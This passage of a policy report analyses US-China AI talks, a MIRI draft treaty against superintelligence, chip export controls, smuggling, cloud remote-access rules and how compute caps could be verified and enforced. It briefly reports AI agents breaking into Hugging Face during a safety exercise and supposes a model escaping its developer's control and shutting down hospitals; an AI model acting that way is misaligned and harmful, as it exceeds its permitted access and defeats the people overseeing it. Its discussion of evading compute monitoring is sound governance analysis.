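The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but it is far from working. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had said which incidents would count or what it would have to tell the other. Two months later, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism. The White House had promised another session of the dialogue by November, but the report doesn't mention one.

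In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects each government to start by requiring its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. Experts interviewed for the article say the two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other through the channel, and appoint technical staff to handle the warnings.

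An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. In a recent example of such a break-in, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set the threshold higher, at serious physical or economic harm such as a hospital shutdown.

The duty to report at home is the useful part for compute policy, because a government that wants large developers to report incidents has to decide which developers count as large, and could define them by the compute they use. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent has also said the two countries expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither the reporting duty nor the exchange would require anyone to train less.

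The understanding on military decisions would require little of either country, at least as Bessent described it, because an army can promise to keep a person in charge without buying fewer chips or letting an inspector into a data centre. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that the countries' competition over AI wouldn't affect the agreement. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but TAG24 notes that little further cooperation followed.

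### Can Trump oppose global rules and want guardrails?

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders at APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* adds that he also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. In the same speech, he called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Yonhap's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He announced the joint guardrails a day later.

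These positions are compatible if Trump objects mainly to rules made by international bodies. He could then agree with another leader to something he would reject from the G20 or the UN. He may also mean so little by "guardrails" that the positions don't conflict. Either way, a limit on training from a British-sponsored G20 compact would probably fail. A declaration on human control has a much better chance, because Trump and Xi have each already said something similar.

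China says it wants global rules. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether China's dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, and he answered that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Another spokesman warned against exclusive groups and called AI a common asset of humanity, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. Xi has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which he said could set governance rules.

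None of these statements proposes a limit on training, though. China gives up very little by supporting global rules while the United States opposes them, and calls for openness also serve its interests because foreign export controls keep it from buying the best chips. Trump's adviser David Sacks claims that China has "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks opposes such limits himself and is describing another government's position, so his claim isn't conclusive.

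Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, says that in earlier talks the American experts wanted to discuss safety while the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls. He concludes that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith. A more charitable interpretation is that China, with a seventh of America's computing power, has good reason to ask about chips before it discusses limits on using them. If both countries agreed to stop at their current levels, China would be agreeing to stay behind.

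### What a treaty to stop superintelligence would say

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* outlines what a treaty binding every capable state would involve. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published the draft in November 2025. They believe that developers are on course to build AI far smarter than people before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that it could cause human extinction. They want to postpone such AI until someone knows how to make it safe, which might take decades.

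The main political terms are these:

- The United States and China lead the coalition and are the first members of its Executive Council, which governs the agreement. They can later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development.
- Members apply the training and hardware limits described earlier. To enforce them, they locate existing AI chips and track new ones.
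- Members also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
- The coalition tries to include every country. It offers members security and access to AI for permitted uses, and can apply export controls and sanctions to states that refuse.

Scher and colleagues explain the joint leadership by estimating how soon competitors would catch up if only a smaller group stopped. If the United States stopped alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together while everyone else continued, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos in six to twelve months. Both estimates for China are at or below the low end of the 12 to 22 months estimated earlier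 from China's computing power.

The training limits are deliberately strict, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek's R1 used about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. Both are over the 10^24 limit, so a developer could keep running either model but couldn't lawfully train another on that scale. The ban on research is meant to stop better algorithms from undermining that limit.

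Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign their proposed agreement soon. They treat the full text as an end goal and set out stages that build up to it, along with steps that different actors could take immediately. The stages make the proposal more useful to a cautious government, which could, for example, support a count of the world's AI chips without deciding whether anyone should stop training.

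### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues concede that the draft has many drawbacks. A halt would give up whatever benefits more capable systems might bring, in medicine or elsewhere, and the loss would grow if the halt lasted for decades. They reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that many people who have studied the question put the risk at around that level. Their evidence for the second claim is mixed. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, which implies that the other 62% gave a lower figure. Someone who thinks the danger is nearer 1% could still want a treaty, but would accept only a much smaller loss of benefits to get one.

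The agreement would also require considerable intrusion. Inspectors would start with continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, which could leak sensitive information, according to the draft. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations, the point where a run needs approval, in about 18 days. A university department could therefore stay within the hardware limit and still need the coalition's permission for a run. The research ban goes further, because officials would have to judge which ideas scientists may pursue, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research.

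Critics can also object to giving two governments this much power over everyone else. The Executive Council could change the training thresholds, and every other member would have to accept them. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so it can respond quickly, and they think any agreement has to reflect who holds power. They admit the arrangement could help authoritarian governments, but they think it would help them less than the present course does.

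Other states have more reason to worry about it. The Netherlands and Taiwan could claim a seat because of their place in the chip supply chain, but Britain would have a weaker case. Britain might spend years promoting a treaty and then have no vote on the most important numbers in it.

Under the draft, the United States would also lose its lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues openly accept. They also say there is no political will for such an agreement, and the loss of that lead is a large part of the reason.

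### Why the leader in a race is harder to persuade

A small calculation helps show what would have to change. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth nothing, and a cap that both sides keep is worth 20 to each. Racing also carries a probability p of a disaster that subtracts 1,000 from each country's payoff. The leader puts its chance of winning at 80%, so racing is worth 80 − 1,000p to it, and it prefers the cap if p is above 6%. The follower puts its chance at 20%, so racing is worth 20 − 1,000p to it, and it prefers the cap if p is above zero.

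If there is a probability c that the other side secretly breaks the cap, wins, and runs the same risk of disaster, p, the cap is worth 20(1 − c) − 1,000pc to a country that keeps it.

| Chance that the other side cheats successfully | The leader prefers a cap if disaster is likelier than | The follower prefers a cap if disaster is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
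| 30% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 14.0% | 2.0% |

The values are invented, and other values would give different thresholds. But the leader always needs to be more worried than the follower to agree, because it has more to give up, and both need to be more worried if they can't check on each other.

Trump officials believe that the United States is ahead and that China would cheat on an agreement. The Associated Press quotes Sacks as saying, "we don't have trust and we can't verify." Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he sees losing the race as one source of danger. Before joining a global agreement, Washington would have to become much more afraid of its own companies' models, less confident of its lead, or more confident in inspections.

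McGuire's experience suggests that China is not the easier of the two to persuade, though it ought to be. His explanation is that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it may rate its chances well above one in five. It may also doubt that Washington would keep a promise, or think a disaster very unlikely. A cap would require Beijing to admit foreign inspectors and accept that it couldn't pass the United States by training larger models.

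China would probably want relief from export controls in return for agreeing to a cap on training. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that keeping chip exports for separate meetings would improve the atmosphere. That may work for an incident channel, but a cap on training is largely an agreement about chips. The United States may also soon have less to offer if Congress passes the chip bills now before it.

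### What rivals have agreed before

Cold War history gives some support to both optimists and sceptics. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An American offer to stop training large models once China had opened its data centres to inspectors could fail over the same disagreement about who acts first.

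Later agreements were narrower. The United States and the Soviet Union spent five years negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but couldn't agree on inspections for underground ones. In 1963 they left underground tests out and banned the rest, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and both sides could count silos by satellite. That same year they joined most of the world in a treaty against biological weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge programme.

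This record weakens Sacks's contrast with the Soviet Union, whose commitments he thinks the United States could verify. For a long time the United States couldn't verify many of them, and the agreements that lasted mostly covered things each side could count for itself. By that standard, the draft treaty's limits on large clusters are its most promising part, provided inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. A few people in an ordinary building could break its ban on research, as they could the biological weapons treaty.

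### Whether an accident would change minds

Supporters of a treaty can reply that current attitudes are a poor guide, because an accident could change them within weeks. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline the following June and signed the test ban in August. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention that obliges them to warn one another of nuclear accidents.

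Both cases also show that such changes tend to be limited. The 1963 treaty let both countries continue testing underground, and they went on building weapons. Governments didn't adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it left each state to regulate its own reactors. Governments give up much less by warning other countries about an accident than by ending the activity that caused it.

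The AI incidents of 2026 have had a similar effect so far. Mythos helped put AI on the agenda at the Beijing summit, and the attack on Hugging Face gave both governments an example of how they might use an incident channel. In about eight weeks, Trump went from wanting AI left exactly where it was to announcing joint guardrails, though other things had happened too, including his party's losses in the midterm elections. The result was only talks and a plan to exchange warnings. McGuire thinks this may already be close to as much cooperation as the relationship allows.

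A worse accident could achieve more, but the effect would depend largely on who seemed responsible. If an American model escaped its developer's control and shut down hospitals in both countries, the two governments would have a common problem. If a Chinese model did the same damage in the United States alone, many Americans would take it as proof that their country needed a bigger lead. Officials might not know at first which had happened, which is a good reason to have the incident channel ready beforehand.

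Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the less concentrated supply chains will become, so an accident in 2030 might produce the will for a treaty that inspectors could no longer enforce. They published a full draft treaty partly so that leaders could adopt it quickly. The 1963 test ban was signed less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but negotiators had been working on it since 1958 and already knew which parts the other side would refuse.

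## How each kind of agreement would be enforced

Supplier states can enforce a chip ban on China without China's agreement, because they regulate their own companies. They refuse licences, prosecute smugglers and cut off dealers who resell to banned customers. But they can't see inside Chinese data centres, so they have to guess how many chips got through and what they are used for. A global regime could send inspectors, but only to countries that had agreed to admit them and had not withdrawn that consent.

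Some agreements would need both methods. If Britain and a few partners capped training runs, they could inspect one another's data centres by consent but would have to rely on export controls to restrain everyone else.

### Licences, prosecutions and the agency behind them

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides on export licences. It can fine a company that ships without one up to twice the value of the goods, or ban it from handling American exports, and prosecutors can ask for prison sentences. The Bureau can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send that company American goods.

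These powers work well against people American courts can reach. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Investigators found more than $50 million in payments from China, and the authorities seized over $50 million in hardware and cash from the wider network. At the H100 price used earlier, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips.

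Cases abroad take longer. The Bureau began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, in 2024, according to Chen's *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*. Press reports allege that at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reached China through a network of companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive. The United States did not blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies until 24 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), and American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating.

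The Bureau is small for this work. In the 2024 fiscal year it had a budget of $191 million and fewer than 600 staff, who also handle exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and thousands of other goods. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, but the chips in the Megaspeed allegations are worth more than thirty times that amount.

### How many chips get through

Smugglers don't report their sales, so every estimate of diverted chips relies on indirect evidence. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 domestic listings for controlled chips. CNAS (2025) reports that the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024, but calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its overall estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, according to Expansión's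 *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents cited earlier, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a running total to the end of 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. More than half of the estimate is therefore undocumented smuggling, which is why its range is so wide. The documented part alone equals about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself.

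Customs records provide a rough check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though some of it may come from differences in how the two countries record a shipment's origin and destination.

For 2026, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, assumes that 276,000 chips will be smuggled. That figure is 4% of the number that American chip companies planned to produce, so it doesn't show that smuggling has doubled since 2024.

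Whether this much leakage matters depends on the rule. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about 4% of the world's AI compute, and a ban that leaks this much can still hold China back a long way. A cap on training can tolerate less leakage, because the 660,000 H100-equivalents, if their owners could bring them together, could complete more than twenty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting 100 days.

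### The gap in third countries

A Chinese developer that can rent chips abroad doesn't have to smuggle them. Since October 2023 the United States has restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule didn't specify whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. Many companies assumed it didn't, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the world's largest importers of AI chips.

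The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies get the equivalent of about 1 million H100s from foreign clouds in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the institute expected this to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. These figures are uncertain, and ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs a know-your-customer scheme, or something similar, to find out how China gets round its controls. But if the institute is even roughly right, renting foreign compute has become at least as important as smuggling, and until recently it was apparently legal.

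### The American rule of November 2026

The United States tried to close this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. The rule creates two licence requirements that are easy to confuse because both cover data centres in South-East Asia.

One rule now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security thinks chips are more likely to reach China through these five countries than through most others, and the Commerce Department can add more countries to the list. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. National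 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must include, such as the number of chips, their processing power, their destination and everyone involved in the deal.

The other depends on the data centre's customers. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo remote access to a large amount of computing power. This applies wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that American operators get no exemption. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but needs one if it will rent a large share of them to a Chinese AI developer.

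The main exception to this second requirement is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Suppliers have to report these arrangements to the Bureau.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries that need a licence, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies. The Bureau's summary doesn't mention the Emirates. The two may differ because the rule also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

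### How the rule treats remote access

The threshold for remote access is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the Bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would perform 2.6×10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A Chinese company that rented slightly less than the threshold could match the compute used for DeepSeek's R1 in about five months, but would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

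An operator can't stay below the limit by splitting the work among its own sites, because the Bureau adds up the computing power of data centres that share their workloads. Holland & Knight explain that the rule also covers indirect access, such as when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train a model for a Chinese company.

Obligations continue after the sale. If a data centre later starts renting enough capacity to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". If a data centre can't or won't explain who its customers are, the Bureau assumes the worst about them and treats the supplier as knowing it.

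The Bureau may not have the legal authority for all of this. It used to advise companies that providing computing capacity wasn't an export. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power, but Congress still hasn't passed it. The Bureau now claims that the 2023 wording already covered some of this business, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. A company facing a penalty could challenge it in court, and if the government lost, much of the gap would reopen.

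There are also signs of disagreement inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the agency issue a rule it hadn't written. The staff who must enforce the rule may have had little say in whether it was enforceable.

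### Why the host countries still matter

The Bureau can threaten a Malaysian data centre, but it has no right to inspect it at will. It needs the host government's help, and the rule puts pressure on that government to provide it. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the American export-control system.

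So far the pressure seems to be working. After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's trade ministry told data centres not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. Its trade minister had already said operators would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports that Singapore's prime minister offered to facilitate American checks on companies there.

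Malaysia has a lot to lose by alienating either the United States or China. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, at about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China at around 38 billion. A government in this position will probably act against a company that the United States names, but it has less reason to look for others itself.

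DBS, a Singaporean bank, expects some investment to move from the five countries to places with fewer restrictions. It estimates in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* that the five have about 7 to 9% of the world's operating data-centre capacity. The worldwide requirement should limit this shift because it applies to Chinese customers wherever the data centre is, but enforcing it still requires identifying those customers.

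### Know-your-customer schemes

"Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," said Jacob Helberg, the State Department official, in Singapore on 1 December. A know-your-customer scheme is meant to answer the other half, which is who uses the chip. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed one in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

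A cloud provider in such a scheme would check a large customer's identity, its real owners, its key staff and the purpose of its work. It would then add up the customer's chip-hours, which it could do from its billing records, and alert the authorities when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier, so a warning set at one tenth of that would go off at about 7 million.

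The number of businesses to supervise is also manageable. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 large data centres worldwide. American regulators already supervise more than 4,000 banks, which must carry out similar checks. The data-centre estimate predates most of the AI building boom, and its upper end is about four times its lower end, so a regulator would first need to compile an accurate list.

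A customer can weaken the scheme by dividing its work among providers that don't compare records, or by using another company to hide its identity. Providers would therefore need to report to a common register, and governments would need to share its contents. Owners who train on their own chips fall outside the scheme unless the law also covers them.

Privacy law would make the records harder to share. Most would concern companies, but some would include personal data about owners, directors and key staff, which EU law protects. If a foreign authority orders a European cloud company to hand over personal data, the company normally needs an international agreement or another recognised legal ground to comply. Companies already face this difficulty under the American rule, because chip suppliers are expected to obtain information about who owns a foreign data centre's customers.

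Governments have solved a similar problem before. The United States wanted records of international bank transfers to trace terrorist funding. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement in February 2010 but accepted a revised one that July, under which Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request. A compute register could have a similar check, but the US and EU needed months to negotiate theirs despite being on friendly terms, and an arrangement with China would be much harder to reach.

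The November rule also requires less than a full scheme would. Suppliers and data centres must find out who controls their customers, but they don't have to tell the government about large training runs by customers from unrestricted countries. The rule would therefore do little to help a British minister find out how many such runs were taking place.

The United States has also relied on such checks inside China. When it made some chips eligible for sale there in January 2026, the licence conditions in the Federal Register required the Chinese buyer to screen its own remote users. American officials can't easily tell whether the buyer does so. A supplier group can make screening a condition of the licence, but its ability to enforce that condition is limited because it can't inspect the buyer's premises.

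### What a global regime would have to verify

Under a global regime, inspectors could enter buildings that house AI chips, but only if they knew where those buildings were. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that someone must control any group of chips large enough to break the agreement. For a cap on training, this means locating existing chips, tracking new ones and checking what all of them are used for.

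**Declaring and locating chips.** Each state would declare its AI chips and their locations, and inspectors would check the declarations against sales records, building permits, electricity use and satellite images. These records make it easier to identify a chip's owner than its location. Epoch AI traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to a company, but its survey of large data centres could place only about 15% of those chips in specific buildings. A serious official search would locate more.

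Satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts, mainly by its cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little under ten months. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore be hard to break in secret, at least for now. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to enforce, because about 290 chips could reach it in 100 days while using only a few hundred kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as thresholds are lowered.

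**Tracking new chips.** Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work today because few plants make advanced chips and the regime could demand that an uncooperative plant stop production. Registration would also make the first step easier, since most unregistered chips would be obsolete after a few years. The regime would have to cover Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the technology would work, not whether Beijing or any other government would allow it.

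**Checking what a cluster is used for.** The cheapest evidence is the data on power use and network traffic that data centres already collect. Training a large model uses a lot of power steadily for weeks and moves a lot of data between chips, and software can learn to recognise this pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a test in which such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The data centres in that test were cooperative, and no one has systematically tested the method against operators who try to disguise their work.

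Even software that is 95% accurate would raise mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose that 1,000 large jobs are running, 10 of them break the rules, and the software misclassifies 5% of both the lawful and the unlawful jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the violations and about fifty lawful jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors would need a way to tell which alarms were real. Power readings alone would be worse, since a climate simulation can look much like a training run, and nobody has published an error rate for them.

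Inspectors could also ask the operator to save copies of the model during training, then repeat a small part of the run and compare the results. This would show whether the declared run took place. It would require either that the operator expose its code and data to the inspectors or that both sides use a trusted computer that neither controlled. Cryptographic proofs could one day remove this problem, but they are among the least mature methods in the survey.

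The most attractive solution would be a chip that counts its own operations and stops when its licence runs out. An H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But Nvidia added them for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware may be able to tamper with them.

Engineers have proposed stronger designs. One would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable essential functions if the licence is invalid. Together they would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. Another design would route everything that enters or leaves the chip through a separate processor in a sealed case. That processor is easier to protect, but nobody has shown how much this design would slow the chip down.

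No working prototype of a governance-grade on-chip meter exists. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and four more years to get it into enough data centres. If they started in early 2027, it would be ready for a treaty sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. On-chip metering therefore can't be the basis of an agreement that governments want to sign next year.

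**Inspection.** In the meantime, human inspectors would have to do much of the checking. They could live near the largest sites, install cameras and power meters, check seals, and visit other buildings at short notice. If they couldn't establish what a cluster was doing, the agreement could require the operator to switch it off, which is easy to verify. Such a shutdown is crude and expensive because it would also stop lawful work, but it requires no new technology.

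| Task | What works today | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Locate existing chips | Declarations, sales records, satellite images of sites above about 10 MW | A reliable way to find small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Track new chips | Registration and inspection at the few advanced factories | Access to every factory, including China's |
| Check how chips are used | Billing data, power readings, software that recognises training at cooperative sites | Proven resistance to disguise; tamper-resistant meters on chips; mature cryptographic proofs |
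| Resolve suspicions | Visits, cameras and seals, and switching chips off | Consent that holds when an inspector asks for something awkward |

Inspections under past agreements have depended heavily on that consent. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspicious sites in North Korea, which had accepted its inspections by treaty. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has done so in more than 25 years. A refusal at least warns the other parties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly recommends hardware that reveals tampering, since no hardware can withstand a determined state indefinitely.

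### When breaking a rule pays

Detection deters violations only if it leads to a penalty. Let p be the chance that a violator gets caught, F the penalty and G the gain from breaking the rule. If violators keep the gain even when caught, they can expect to lose by breaking the rule when p × F > G, so p has to be above G ÷ F.

Suppose an established chip dealer could make a $20 million profit on an illegal $100 million sale. If the fine is twice the sale's value, or $200 million, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter the dealer. Losing its supply from Nvidia would hurt it even more. But if a shell company set up for a single deal owns only $10 million, a fine can't take more than that, so prison sentences for the people behind it matter.

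A buyer state is more like the dealer. If it would gain $20 billion from hosting a forbidden training run and lose $100 billion from being cut off from new chips, a 20% chance of detection is enough to offset the gain.

Sanctions may not deter a great power. Suppose China or the United States believes that secretly breaking a cap would give it an advantage worth $1 trillion, and that the sanctions other states could agree on would cost it $300 billion. It would break the cap even if it were certain to be caught. The real penalty might be even smaller, because a great power can retaliate. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days of the November rule's release, even though that dispute was only over rented chips.

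Deterrence is easier if inspectors catch the violation early, because the other parties could then restart their own training before the violator pulled ahead. The violator would lose its advantage (G) as well as paying the penalty (F), so the condition becomes p × (F + G) > G, and p has to be above 1,000 ÷ 1,300, or 77%.

| Violator | Gain | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
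| Established firm | $20 million | $200 million | 10% |
| Shell company | $20 million | $10 million | No chance is high enough |
| Buyer state that loses its chip supply | $20 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| Great power that keeps its advantage | $1 trillion | $300 billion | No chance is high enough |
| Great power caught in time to lose it | $1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 77% |

These amounts are invented, and a government that feared an AI disaster would value winning much less. But they illustrate why a supplier group can discipline firms and small states without inspectors, provided it catches a reasonable share of violators, and why a treaty between great powers needs far better detection. With today's methods, inspectors might catch more than 77% of attempts to train on tens of thousands of chips, because the clusters are large and the runs last for months. They would be very unlikely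 to catch that share of attempts using a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

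## What it costs when the world splits into rival groups

States that agree on compute rules without their rivals may prompt those rivals to form their own group. Such a split could do harm in four ways. Rival institutions could adopt conflicting rules. Rival supply chains could end the dependence on American technology that makes export controls work. Developers could move training to places with laxer rules. Companies that work across borders could have to satisfy several regulators for the same model. Institutions and supply chains have clearly begun to split. The evidence that safety rules drive training abroad is much weaker, and the cost of duplicated paperwork looks small so far.

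### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more states signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories. According to The Business Times' *Waico*, no G7 or EU country had joined as of the autumn, so China was the only major chip-making state in the organisation.

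The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) goes through the WAICO agreement article by article and lists its purposes as wider access to AI, international cooperation, a fair environment for development, and joint work on risks. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include aligning members' governance rules and technical standards, supporting open-source work, and building a platform to match supply and demand among members.

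None of these functions regulates compute. WAICO has no power to cap training, inspect data centres or make cloud companies report their customers. The platform might one day help members find chips or cloud capacity outside American channels, but that would increase the supply of compute without limiting anyone's use of it.

On paper, WAICO can make decisions more easily than the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has a veto. Its Council seeks consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, as long as two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of them could pass a decision. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles this way without a new treaty, and that the UN might then find them hard to ignore.

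The organisation may start out much smaller than its list of signatories suggests, because the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China ratified it in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a personal page that relays a foreign ministry briefing. The Russian government has also accepted it. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, so it is unclear whether a third state has ratified.

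Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plans for WAICO with 14 other AI bodies and documents. They scored how strongly each emphasised various principles, then subtracted the total for rights and safety from the total for sovereignty, development and openness. WAICO got +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN's panel and dialogue 0. Of the planned and existing organisations in the sample, only WAICO would both put development first and admit any state without testing its values. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team scored WAICO from China's statements before the agreement existed, so the result describes what China was offering and can't show how the organisation will behave.

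Based on the scores, the two groups seem to work mostly on different problems, so they have few rules that could conflict. The risk is that their technical standards diverge. If WAICO and the Western bodies counted a model's training compute or defined a serious incident differently, governments that wanted a worldwide cap would have to reconcile those differences first.

### The American letter and Kazakhstan

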